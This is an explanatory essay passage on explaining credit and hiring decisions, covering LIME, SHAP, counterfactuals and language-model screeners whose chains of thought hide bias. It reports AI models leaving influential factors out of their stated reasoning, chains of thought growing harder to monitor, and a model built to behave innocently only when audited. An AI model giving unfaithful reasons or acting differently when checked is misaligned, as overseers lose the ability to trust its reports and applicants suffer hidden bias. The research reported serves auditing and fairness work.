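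The result can depend on the size of the neighbourhood. Suppose a model ignores credit use up to half the limit and deducts points above that, and an applicant uses 0.45 of her limit. With a very small σ, nearly all the copies that count are below 0.5, so LIME gives credit use a weight of about zero. With a larger σ, many copies above 0.5 also count, so credit use gets a negative weight. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that if a model is irregular even close to the applicant, no simple model may be faithful to it there. They suggest measuring how well the simple model fits the copies and showing that figure to the user.

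### Shapley values: dividing the score among the inputs

In game theory, Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) adapts them to models in a method called SHAP, which treats the inputs as the players and the model's output as the winnings. The calculation starts from the average output, reveals the applicant's facts one at a time and records how much each one changes the output.

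The order in which the software reveals facts can change the effect it assigns to each one. Suppose an ensemble subtracts 1.0 from z only when an applicant has both a missed payment and high credit use, and the software compares her with someone who has neither. If it reveals the missed payment first, z stays the same, and revealing her high credit use then lowers z by 1.0. In the opposite order, the missed payment lowers z by 1.0 and the high credit use has no effect. The Shapley value is a fact's average effect over all possible orders, so it is −0.5 for each fact.

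For input i among M inputs, the general formula is

φᵢ = sum over S of [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

S is any set of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and v(S) is the expected output when only those inputs are known. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With 20 inputs there are more than a million sets of known inputs, so the software often has to estimate.

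Lundberg and Lee proved that only this formula divides an output among inputs while satisfying three conditions: the contributions add up to the output, a missing input has a contribution of zero, and an input's contribution doesn't fall if the model changes so that the input matters more.

For a weighted sum of unrelated inputs, the formula reduces to weight × (applicant's value − average value). Suppose the invented lender's average applicant has an income of 50, uses 0.3 of her credit limit and has 0.2 missed payments. Her z is 2.26, and the refused applicant's is 0.8. The contributions in the table account for the difference of 1.46. Credit use counts most against the refused applicant, followed closely by the missed payment.

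| Input | Her value | Average applicant | Contribution | Other comparison group | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 40 | 50 | −0.30 | 50 | −0.30 |
| Share of credit limit used | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.60 | 0.5 | −0.20 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.2 | −0.56 | 0.2 | −0.56 |
| **Total** | | | **−1.46** | | **−1.06** |

In the last two columns, the lender instead compares her only with other people who want a loan to pay off their card debts, and who use half of their limit on average. Her application and the formula are the same, but the contribution of her credit use shrinks to −0.20 and the missed payment becomes the main reason.

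### Counterfactual explanations: what would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the input that would have led to a different decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of someone who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have got it with £45,000. The paper proposes such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a different one next time, and notes that applicants can do all this without following the model's internal logic.

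The refused applicant's z is 0.586 below the pass mark of 1.386. Any one of three changes would have closed the gap:

- no missed payment, which raises z to 1.5
- credit use of about 0.30 instead of 0.60
- an income of about 59,600 instead of 40,000

Combinations work too. An income of 50,000 with credit use of 0.45 gives a z of 1.4.

With so many possible answers, the software needs a rule for choosing one. Wachter and colleagues look for the altered application x′ that minimises

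λ × (f(x′) − target)² + d(x, x′)

The first part measures how far the model's output for x′ is from the desired output, and the second part, d, measures how far x′ is from the real application x. The software increases λ until the output is close enough to the desired one. Wachter and colleagues calculate d by dividing the change in each input by that input's median absolute deviation, roughly the typical distance between a person's value and the median, and adding up the results.

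Suppose the typical distance is 10,000 for income and 0.2 for credit use. The income change then has a size of 1.96 and the credit change 1.5, so the lender would tell her to reduce her credit use. At another lender, whose applicants' incomes vary more, the typical distance for income might be 15,000. The income change would then be only 1.31, so that lender would tell her to earn more, even though both lenders score her with the same formula. The method also fails for missed payments. Most applicants have none, so the typical distance is zero, and the software can't divide by zero. The lender has to choose another scale for that input.

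Adding up plain differences tends to put the whole change into one or two inputs, which keeps the explanation short, while adding up squared differences spreads the change across more inputs. With the first lender's scales and the missed payment left unchanged, squared differences would give an income of 47,000 and credit use of 0.41.

A poor choice of distance measure can produce nonsensical explanations. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score, then looked for changes that would have given each student an average prediction. When they used squared differences without adjusting for scale, the results included grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4, because earlier grades have a much narrower range than exam scores. Adjusting for scale produced sensible grades.

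In the same experiment, the counterfactuals for Black students changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of the ways to change the result.

### Which one is "the" reason?

Suppose the invented lender has room for one reason in its refusal letter. Shapley values point to credit use if the lender compares the applicant with all applicants, and to the missed payment if it compares her with people who have card debts. Counterfactuals can point to any of the three inputs, depending on how the lender measures distance. All these answers are faithful to the formula, so the lender can choose the one it prefers without lying.

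The choice can affect what she does next. If the missed payment belongs to someone else, correcting the record would get her the loan. But a letter that mentions only her credit use gives her no reason to check the record, so she might spend a year paying off her cards when one phone call could have corrected the error.

United States law requires lenders to give reasons, but its guidance allows more than one way to choose them. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) quotes an official interpretation that suggests two. A lender can compare an applicant's score on each factor with the average for people at or just above the pass mark, or for everyone who applied. Lenders usually give no more than four reasons. The invented lender could therefore list all three of its inputs, but a lender whose model uses hundreds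 has to leave most of them out.

Merrick and Taly (2019) show in *The Explanation Game* how much the comparison group matters. They trained a model with five inputs on real loan records from LendingClub and explained why it rejected a borrower with a high income. When they compared the borrower with all applicants, the number of recently opened accounts contributed 0.10 to the predicted risk, while credit score, income and the ratio of debt to income contributed almost nothing. When they compared the borrower with accepted applicants only, recent accounts contributed 0.11 and the other three rose to between 0.02 and 0.03. The main reason was the same both times, which is reassuring, but a lender that had to list four reasons would get a better list from the second comparison.

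They recommend stating the comparison in the question, for example by asking why the model gave this applicant a worse score than the people it accepted. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) also chooses its reference point from applications the lender would approve. Such applications seem the better reference for a refusal letter, since comparing a refused applicant with other refused people does little to explain why she failed.

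Someone still has to choose the comparison. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) calculates exact Shapley values for groups of related inputs and warns that contributions can add up perfectly even if the comparison is inappropriate. A large contribution from a group of card-related inputs also does not show whether the applicant's balance was too high or her limit too low, and these problems call for different remedies.

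### When explanations disagree

A lender can try several explanation methods and see whether they agree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, and 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled that bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

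Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on several kinds of model and data. For a neural network trained on criminal defendants' records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods disagreed more on German credit records, possibly because those have 20 inputs instead of seven, which leaves more room for different rankings.

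Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. For the invented lender, LIME would give income a positive weight, because a higher income raises the score. The Shapley value for the refused applicant's income is negative, because she earns less than average. Both are right, but a lender that read the LIME weight as a Shapley value might tell her that her income counted in her favour.

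The people who use these methods often don't know how to choose between them. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations to 25 researchers and engineers and asked which they would rely on if the two disagreed. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know what to do. Tests of faithfulness can also conflict. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines this problem for American refusal notices.

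A single method can also produce different explanations depending on how an analyst prepares the data. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, found that ordinary steps such as grouping a number into bands can substantially change SHAP's results even if the model stays the same. In a later comparison, *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), banding reversed between 0.8% and 5.8% of the model's decisions but materially changed the SHAP contributions in a large majority of cases. The rankings of inputs barely changed, so the problem is smaller for a lender that only has to rank its reasons. LIME was less stable. Because it draws its copies at random, running it again changed its ranking more than banding did.

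SHAP can also attribute part of a score to an input the model never uses. Merrick and Taly imagine a removal company whose model recommends every man and no woman. Half of the applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 10% are women who don't. A man who lifts well scores 1.0, which is 0.1 above the average. SHAP divides that 0.1 equally between being male and lifting well, although the model ignores lifting. This happens because every good lifter in the data is a man, so knowing that someone lifts well reveals his sex. A manager who read this explanation would think that half of the man's advantage over the average came from a relevant skill.

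Another version of SHAP breaks the link between the inputs by filling in unknown facts from randomly chosen applicants. It gives the whole 0.1 to being male. However, it tests the model on combinations of facts that may not exist in this data, such as a woman who lifts well.

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) rates exact SHAP values five out of five for including only inputs that influence the result. The authors based their ratings on reading the literature, and the removal company case shows that the SHAP rating can't be right for every version of the method. Their rating of one out of five for LIME's stability fits the evidence better.

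### Explanations built to look innocent

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a dishonest lender can build a discriminatory model for which these methods produce innocent explanations.

The trick works because LIME and SHAP explain a model by testing it on artificial applications. Many of these are odd, such as a 19-year-old with a 20-year-old bank account, so software can learn to recognise them. For example, a lender that wants to refuse people from certain postcodes could use postcode to decide real applications and switch to a rule based on income whenever an application looks artificial. LIME would then mostly test the income rule and list income as the reason, which is accurate for that rule but not for the one that decides real applications.

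*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of over 300 publications (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), concludes that post-hoc methods are structurally incapable of certifying that a model's reasoning is fair. That seems right for an auditor who can only run the model and read the explanations. But an auditor with access to the code could find the switch. Even one who can only run the model could take real applications, change the postcode to another plausible one and see whether the decisions change. The lender's software would probably treat the altered applications as real, since they would still look real. This behavioural test, of the kind Shen recommends, would catch the discrimination that the explanation hid.

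### What a counterfactual leaves out

A counterfactual explanation is harder to fake, because anyone who can run the model can check whether the suggested change would alter the decision. But it can be true and still mislead the applicant. Barocas and colleagues describe several assumptions behind such explanations.

One assumption behind these explanations is that people can change a single fact and leave the others as they are. An applicant who is told she needs a higher income may take a better-paid job. If the model also counts time with the current employer, the new job could get her refused again. Her refusal letter never mentioned length of employment, so she couldn't have known that changing jobs might count against her. She may also follow the advice in a way the lender didn't intend, such as getting a higher credit limit instead of paying off debt.

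A smaller change on the lender's scale is not always easier to make. Reducing credit use by 0.3 may take one transfer for someone with savings and two years for someone without them. The lender could give better advice if it collected more information about applicants' lives, but applicants would then have to give up privacy to get that advice. If the lender always suggests the easiest change, an applicant may never learn that something she can't change, such as her race, weighed heavily against her.

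The letter can also go out of date. Lenders regularly retrain their models, so by the time the applicant has cut her credit use to 0.30, the pass mark may have changed. Wachter and colleagues think the lender should treat the explanation as a promise and approve anyone who makes the change. That would be fairer to her, though the lender would have to make some loans that its new model rates as too risky.

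Progress towards the suggested value doesn't always help either. A model might favour people who have been in a job for two to four years over those who have stayed for five or more, so an applicant who waits too long would miss her chance. Some models reward changes that make no sense. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (2026) gives an example in which a model trained on German credit data rejected an applicant but accepted them when they asked to borrow slightly more.

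All these choices give the lender power. Barocas and colleagues point out that a lender decides what interest rate to charge as well as whether to lend. It could tell an applicant what change would qualify her for an expensive loan but not what she would need for a cheaper one, and she might not realise that a cheaper one was possible.

Wachter and colleagues recommend giving the applicant several counterfactuals, which would reduce that power. But each one reveals part of the lender's model. From the three changes listed earlier, the refused applicant can work out that about 19,600 of income counts as much as 0.3 of her credit limit. With a few more letters from other applicants, someone could reconstruct the whole formula. A lender that wants to keep its model secret therefore has a reason to offer as few counterfactuals as it can.

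None of the three methods can show by itself that a refusal was a mistake, because they describe what the model did, not whether the applicant would have repaid.

### Do explanations help people know when to rely on a model?

A loan officer may also read these explanations when she decides whether to follow a model's advice. Ideally, they would lead her to follow it when it is right and override it when it is wrong.

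A loan officer can follow a model more often without getting better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose the model is right about 80 of 100 applicants, and she follows 85% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones. She makes 71 correct decisions, 68 by following the model and three by overriding it. If explanations make the model more persuasive and she follows 95% of both, she makes 77, still fewer than the 80 she would make by always agreeing. To beat the model, she has to follow its right answers more often than its wrong ones. If she followed 95% of the right ones and half of the wrong ones, she would make 86 correct decisions.

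Early experiments found little sign of this. In the first of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' apartment-price experiments, 1,250 people used a model with either two or eight inputs, and seeing its weights didn't significantly change how closely they followed it. The experiments also showed that seeing a simple model's workings can make its large errors harder to spot.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested explanations of an AI's individual answers. About 1,600 people judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from a law school entrance exam. The AI helping them was about as accurate as they were, so each had a chance to correct the other's mistakes. On some tasks, people who saw the AI's answer and its confidence did better than people or the AI did alone. Adding an explanation didn't improve their results further,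 but it made them more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

One possible reason is that checking an explanation takes effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments with 731 people who had to find the exit of a maze. An AI suggested an exit, and in some conditions an explanation marked the route to it. The explanation made little difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions in easy mazes, which they could solve themselves, but they accepted fewer in hard mazes, where following the marked route was much less work than solving the maze. People also relied less on wrong suggestions when explanations were easier to check or when more money was at stake.

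More recent evidence supports this. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and there was no evidence that explanations changed this. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found that people trusted systems moderately more when they were more explainable. But if people don't become better at spotting wrong answers, some of that extra trust is unwarranted.

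Language models write fluent explanations, which may make the problem worse. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made participants rely more on the model's answers, both correct and incorrect. They relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

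### Explanations that people can check

Fok and Weld (2023) propose in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. A marked route through a maze does this well, because anyone who follows a route to the wrong exit will see that it crosses a wall. With a list of the words that made a review seem positive, the reader still has to judge the whole review to check the answer. On this view, even a perfectly faithful account of a model's reasoning may be useless to someone who has to decide whether its answer is right.

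The proposal fits the maze experiments and the effect of sources in Kim and colleagues' study. It also suggests that explanations will help loan officers less than many lenders hope. If a Shapley value points to the missed payment, the officer can check whether the payment was really late and whether it was the applicant's. This helps her catch a false input, which could matter a great deal to the applicant, but it doesn't help her check whether the applicant will default.

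Recruiters can check some results from hiring software but not others. If the software rejects a nurse because her résumé doesn't mention a licence, a recruiter can confirm that in a minute by reading the résumé. If it gives her a low score for "leadership potential" and highlights three sentences, the recruiter can see where the score came from but can't tell whether it is right.

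## Language models as screeners: stated reasons and internal evidence

A language model that gives a nurse a low score for "leadership potential" can also write a paragraph explaining why. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text that researchers call a chain of thought. The trees in a credit model produce no such text. If a chain of thought accurately described how the model reached its answer, an employer would get process evidence in ordinary language with every decision.

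### Why a chain of thought looks like process evidence

A language model writes one token at a time, each a word or part of a word. It computes every token from all the text before it, including what it has just written. Reasoning written before the verdict can therefore help produce it, unlike a LIME or SHAP explanation, which is computed after the decision.

A language model's written reasons can help produce its verdict without revealing what influenced them. The model has already read the applicant's name when it writes its reasons. One name might make it slightly more likely to describe an applicant's army experience as "transferable", and another to describe the same experience as "dated". The verdict would then follow from the reasoning, and the reasoning partly from the name, but a recruiter wouldn't find the name among the reasons.

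Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which a chain of thought can be unfaithful:

- The model has in effect settled on an answer already, and the text only justifies it.
- The model needs the extra computation that writing makes possible, but the words don't describe that computation.
- The exact wording carries information that an ordinary reader can't see.

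Researchers test for each problem differently. To check whether the reasoning only justifies an answer the model had already settled on, they add something to the prompt that changes the answer and see whether the reasoning mentions it. To check whether the reasoning describes the model's computation, they alter the reasoning and see whether the answers get worse as expected. To detect information hidden in the wording, they reword the reasoning without changing its apparent meaning and see whether the answers change.

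*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) showed that a model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. In one test, the correct option in every worked example in the prompt was (A). Models then tended to choose (A) even when it was wrong, and their explanations didn't mention the pattern. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran a similar test on newer models that write long chains of thought. Its researchers put hints about the answer into the questions, and the models often used a hint without mentioning it.

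AI developers now read chains of thought to catch misbehaviour, so the reliability of the text matters to them, but it seems to be getting less useful for this purpose. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI described its GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as substantially harder to monitor this way than its earlier models. Google DeepMind also called its Gemini 4 Argon more challenging to monitor, though it still found the reasoning legible and informative. None of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic publishes a full set of faithfulness tests. An employer may not see the raw chain of thought, because developers worry that competitors could train models on it.

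### The same résumé with different names

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether language models treat job applicants differently by race and gender. They varied the names and pronouns on 111 real résumés of information technology workers to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate. A model then decided whether to interview each candidate. Since the rest of the résumé stayed the same, a consistent difference in interview rates had to come from the name or pronouns.

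Every prompt also included one of four instructions not to discriminate, ranging from a short reminder of the law to several paragraphs on equal opportunity. Earlier studies had found that such instructions largely removed bias. They also did so in a simple version of this test, where the gap was below 2 percentage points in all four open-weight models (models whose internal numbers anyone can download).

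The researchers then made the prompt more like one an employer would write by adding the name of a company, such as Meta or General Motors, along with job details and a description of its culture from its careers page. The instructions against discrimination stayed the same, but the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. The commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no.

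Asking the commercial models to write their reasoning first made the gap disappear. It came back when the prompt also told them to accept only candidates in the top 10%. An employer that had tested its screener before adding that instruction would have found no gap.

The largest gap was 12 points averaged over the four instructions, and 15 points for a single combination of model, company and instruction. The gaps always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Meta's careers page has passages about including people from all backgrounds, so the researchers deleted them, but the gaps stayed about the same.

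Other studies suggest that 12 points is closer to the worst case than the typical gap. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models with paired applications. The only model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured white candidates by 2.1 points. The later models showed either no racial gap or a preference for Black candidates of at most 3.0 points. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) tested 29 models across 177 occupations and also found an advantage for Black and female candidates, but a penalty for disabled candidates. An employer therefore can't assume that a new model will have the same bias as the last one, or that a model that favours one disadvantaged group will favour another.

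### Neutral reasons for opposite decisions

Karvonen and Marks searched the models' reasoning for references to race or gender, using keywords and a review by GPT-4o. They searched only conditions in which the decisions were measurably biased, and found no mentions. They then tested Claude 4 Sonnet, which had been trained specifically to reason. In one test, it selected Black and female candidates for interviews at rates 10 to 11 percentage points higher, and changing the name or pronoun changed its decision on 63 résumés. Its reasoning for those 63 never mentioned race or gender.

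One of these résumés described about 20 years of technical experience, mostly in the military. When the name was Tamika Williams, the model recommended an interview. Its explanation listed two concerns, that the experience was all in government and that the résumé could look more polished, but said the skills were transferable. When the name was Todd Baker, the model rejected him and gave the same two concerns as the reasons. Each explanation is reasonable on its own, so a recruiter would have to compare them to notice anything wrong.

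Karvonen and Marks suggest that reasoning may be more faithful on tasks that a model can't do without it, such as a long calculation. Screening isn't such a task, since the models in their tests could also answer with only a yes or no. Most résumés also contain enough strengths and weaknesses to support either answer.

Even so, the text has some use. If it cites the applicant's race as a reason, the employer has learned something important. But the absence of any mention of race is not evidence that race made no difference.

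### Editing the model instead of instructing it

Employers have simpler options than changing the model, but these don't work very well. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the effects of telling a model to ignore race and gender, or to estimate what it would have decided without knowing them. Both instructions reduced bias overall, but they made the answers less like those the model gave when it didn't have the information. In some cases, a model that had favoured a group became biased against it.

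Removing names doesn't solve the problem either. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni technology network to anonymous résumés. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white college of broadly similar standing in the same city (Georgetown or Emory). The open-weight models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges.

Their own remedy changes the numbers inside the model. As a language model reads, each of its successive stages, or layers, turns every token into a long list of numbers called an activation. An activation can be treated as a point in space, and a property such as the race suggested by a name often corresponds roughly to a direction in that space. The method works in four steps:

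1. Run the model on prompts that signal one group or the other, and average the activations for each group, layer by layer.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number in the result by how much it normally varies, and scale the whole list to a length of 1. This gives the direction, u.
3. Measure how far each group's average lies along u, and take the midpoint, b.
4. Whenever the model processes a new application, move every activation along u until it reaches b.

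In symbols, step 4 replaces an activation v with

v′ = v − (v·u − b) × u

where v·u is the projection of v on u, or how far v lies along that direction.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, equally variable. If the average for white names is (6, 2) and the average for Black names is (2, −1), the difference is (4, 3) and u is (0.8, 0.6). The averages lie at 6 and 1 along u, so the midpoint is 3.5. If an applicant's activation is (5, 5), it lies at 7. The method subtracts 3.5 × (0.8, 0.6), which leaves (2.2, 2.9), and this lies at the midpoint. An activation that started below the midpoint would move up to it. The method changes only the part of the activation that lies along u.

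Karvonen and Marks tried this on the four open-weight models, for race and gender together. The remaining gaps were usually under 1 point and always under 2.5 points. The table shows the changes in scores on MMLU (a multiple-choice test of general knowledge) and in the interview rate in a realistic setting that had produced bias.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
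|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Editing the activations reduces general ability only slightly, except in Gemma-3 12B, where the loss is larger. The Gemma-3 models were sensitive to this kind of editing, and a cruder version, which moved activations to zero instead of the midpoint, left them unable to give valid answers.

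The interview rates are a bigger concern. In the simple setting, the edit changed them by at most 1.8 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute the larger changes in the table mainly to correcting bias, but that can't fully explain the last row. An overall rate of 53.5% and a racial gap of 12 points imply that Gemma-3 12B interviewed 59.5% of the favoured group before the edit. Levelling the two groups should have produced an overall rate below that, but the edited model interviewed 67% of candidates. The edit apparently made this model more lenient towards everyone, so an employer would also have to check whether it still picked suitable people.

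Karvonen and Marks judged the remedy by its results, running the paired résumés through the edited models and measuring the gap again. This test was necessary because moving activations to the midpoint guarantees that they agree along one direction, but not that the decisions will agree, since the model may also represent race in other ways. They had found the directions using separate, artificial prompts with explicit signs of race and gender, and the edit still reduced the gap between colleges. This makes it more likely that the direction represents race and not just the spelling of certain names. But the evidence is limited to the résumés and prompts they tested, and to Black and white, male and female candidates.

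### Searching for reasons nobody thought to test

Karvonen and Marks decided in advance to test race and gender. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built software that generates its own candidate factors to test. It looks for unverbalized biases, which are factors that systematically shift a model's decisions but don't appear as reasons in its chain of thought. "Bias" is a neutral term here, since an unstated factor may be legitimate.

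The researchers tested seven models on 1,336 hiring cases, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. The hiring cases used real résumés, while the loan and university applications were synthetic. For each task, a separate language model read 30 of the cases and suggested factors that might influence a biased human. Another model then wrote two versions of each case, one that strengthened the factor and one that weakened or removed it. The software discarded 42% of the suggested factors because the two versions also differed in other ways.

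The model under test then made a decision on each version. To see whether a factor mattered, the software applied McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs where the decision flipped. If the factor makes no difference, flips in each direction should be about equally common.

For example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application gave the applicant a minority religion instead of a majority one. The published figures imply that the decision differed in roughly 350 of the 2,500 pairs, about 221 in favour of the minority religion and 129 against it. If both directions were equally likely, a split that uneven would occur about once in a million times. The software tested dozens of factors for each model, some of which would have looked significant by chance, so it used a stricter threshold. With 100 factors, it would divide the usual 5%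 threshold by 100.

The software also checked the reasoning in the flipped pairs. It counted a factor as unstated if the reasoning cited it in at most 30% of them, and even dismissing the factor as irrelevant counted as citing it. Claude's reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of the flipped pairs. In one pair, the applicant's debt-to-income ratio was the same in both versions, but Claude treated it as an insurmountable problem when it rejected one and as outweighed by creditworthiness when it approved the other.

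The table gives some other examples. The last column is the share of flipped pairs in which the reasoning cited the factor.

| Task | Model | Favoured version | Effect (points) | Cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority ethnicity | 6.0 | 1.7% |
| Loans | Gemma 3 27B | Formal writing | 4.4 | 2.4% |
| Loans | Gemma 3 12B | English without errors | 3.5 | 1.0% |
| Hiring | QwQ-32B | Spanish skills | 4.0 | 11.8% |
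| Admissions | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Female applicant | 4.3 | 10.9% |

In one pair of applications from the table's first row, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude treated the figure as a sign of possible fraud in its reasoning and rejected him. When it described him as African American, Claude treated the same figure as a strong income and approved him. It is sensible to doubt that a janitor earns that much, and a loan officer who read only the rejection would probably have agreed with it.

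Across the three tasks, every unstated gender effect favoured women and every unstated effect of race or ethnicity favoured the minority group. Karvonen and Marks's tests showed the same pattern, but the effects here were smaller, ranging from 1.5 to 6.0 points. The preferences for formal and error-free English could disadvantage immigrants, and an employer or lender that tested only for race and gender would miss them.

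### How strong the evidence is

Arcuschin and colleagues tested their software by instructing a model to favour certain applicants. When they also told the model to hide the reason, the software detected the bias in 85% of cases. When they told the model to state the reason openly, the software correctly never listed the bias as hidden.

The effects the paper found in ordinary models are less certain. Of the 52 it reported, 17 have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, which normally means there may be no effect. This is probably less serious than it sounds, because the intervals seem to have been calculated as if the two versions of each case came from unrelated applicants, which makes them too wide. For the religion effect, the published interval is 0.4 to 7.0 points, but one that accounted for the pairing would be roughly 2 to 5.

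The wording of the test cases matters more. The researchers had software rewrite the same résumés three times and gave all three versions to Gemma 3 12B. The advantage from being female was 2.0 points twice and 0.2 points once. Willingness to relocate, which the software had not flagged, made a difference of 2.2 to 3.1 points, at least as much as race did. A factor the software doesn't flag may therefore still matter. The software also can't find a factor that its language model never suggests.

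Many factors affected decisions but were left off the list of unstated factors because the models' reasoning cited them. Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning was especially explicit, citing one factor related to race in 67.5% of ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In university admissions, it sometimes favoured an applicant because her background would add diversity. Citing such a factor doesn't make its use acceptable, but it lets the decision-maker see the reason and object to it.

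### Learning a model's rule from outside

Arcuschin and colleagues, like Karvonen and Marks, changed one input at a time and observed the decision to find out which inputs a model uses, which is a form of process evidence. Arcuschin and colleagues never examined a model's internals, and Karvonen and Marks did so only after they had found the gaps. Like the tests Shen recommends, this method requires only the ability to run the model, so an employer that rents its software can also use it.

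With enough controlled changes, a tester can estimate how much weight a model gives to each input. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues did this for Gemini 2.0 Flash in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), using data from a large European freelance marketplace. They made 10,800 profiles of software developers, one for each possible combination of skills, experience, price, reputation and name. They paired each profile with 16 project descriptions and asked the model to score all 172,800 pairs out of 10.

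A weighted sum of the facts accounted for 90% of the variation in the scores. In this setting, the language model behaved much like the invented lender's points table. The biggest penalties were for too little experience and no earlier projects on the platform. Gender, ethnicity and education had very little effect on average.

The remaining 10% corresponds to a typical error of about 0.4 points out of 10, which could easily change who makes a shortlist. The weights also varied with the freelancer's perceived gender and ethnicity, so the same qualification could count more for one person than for another. Results from these tidy profiles may not hold for ordinary résumés, since two models that agree on the tested cases can still differ on others.

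### What a model's internals can show about one applicant

Researchers have also begun to look for bias inside models whose decisions appear fair. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name suggested a Black or a white applicant. (Both work at the Bank of England, but they give only their own views.) Gemma-3 12B approved the two groups equally often, but its activations for the two groups grew further apart from layer to layer until close to the last one.

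To test whether this difference could affect decisions, the researchers added it to the activations for individual applications. At some layers this reversed nearly all the decisions. Shifting the activations for applications with white names towards the Black average changed many decisions, while the opposite shift changed few. In another model, Qwen2.5, this pattern was reversed.

Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that fair decisions in a test are not enough to show that a model is safe to use. Their experiment shows that the model keeps information about race that can change its decisions. But they added 5 to 40 times the average difference between the two groups. An ordinary name is unlikely to produce a signal that strong, and at its normal strength the signal didn't produce a gap in approvals. The finding is better read as a warning that a different prompt might bring out the bias, as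 the company descriptions did in Karvonen and Marks's tests.

In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) similarly found that gender, race and social class shifted several models' internal estimates of a person's competence, even where the models' answers showed no gap. Changing those estimates also changed decisions in a hiring task.

Karvonen and Marks looked for internal signs that would predict which models become biased in real use, and found a suggestive pattern across a few models. They got inconsistent results when they tried to predict which of their instructions against discrimination would fail. Tripathy and Buckmann used a tool that breaks activations into more readable parts, but couldn't trace the racial difference to specific features inside the model.

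This evidence cannot yet show whether a rejected applicant's race or gender decided her case. A signal of race in the activations for her résumé would show only that the model had encoded the race her name suggests. An employer with an open-weight model could neutralise that signal and run her résumé again, but a changed decision would be hard to interpret. Gemma-3 12B selected many more applicants for interview after this edit, so she might have been selected for reasons unrelated to race.

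The employer would learn more by changing the name on her résumé. One comparison isn't enough, because many models give somewhat random answers. In the religion test, about 129 decisions flipped against the group that the model favoured overall, so a single flip is weak evidence about its cause. Suppose the employer runs her résumé 100 times with her own name and 100 times with another, and the model recommends an interview 40 times with her name and 60 times with the other. If the name made no difference, a gap that large would appear in fewer than 1 in 100 such tests, so the employer would have good evidence that the name affected her chances.

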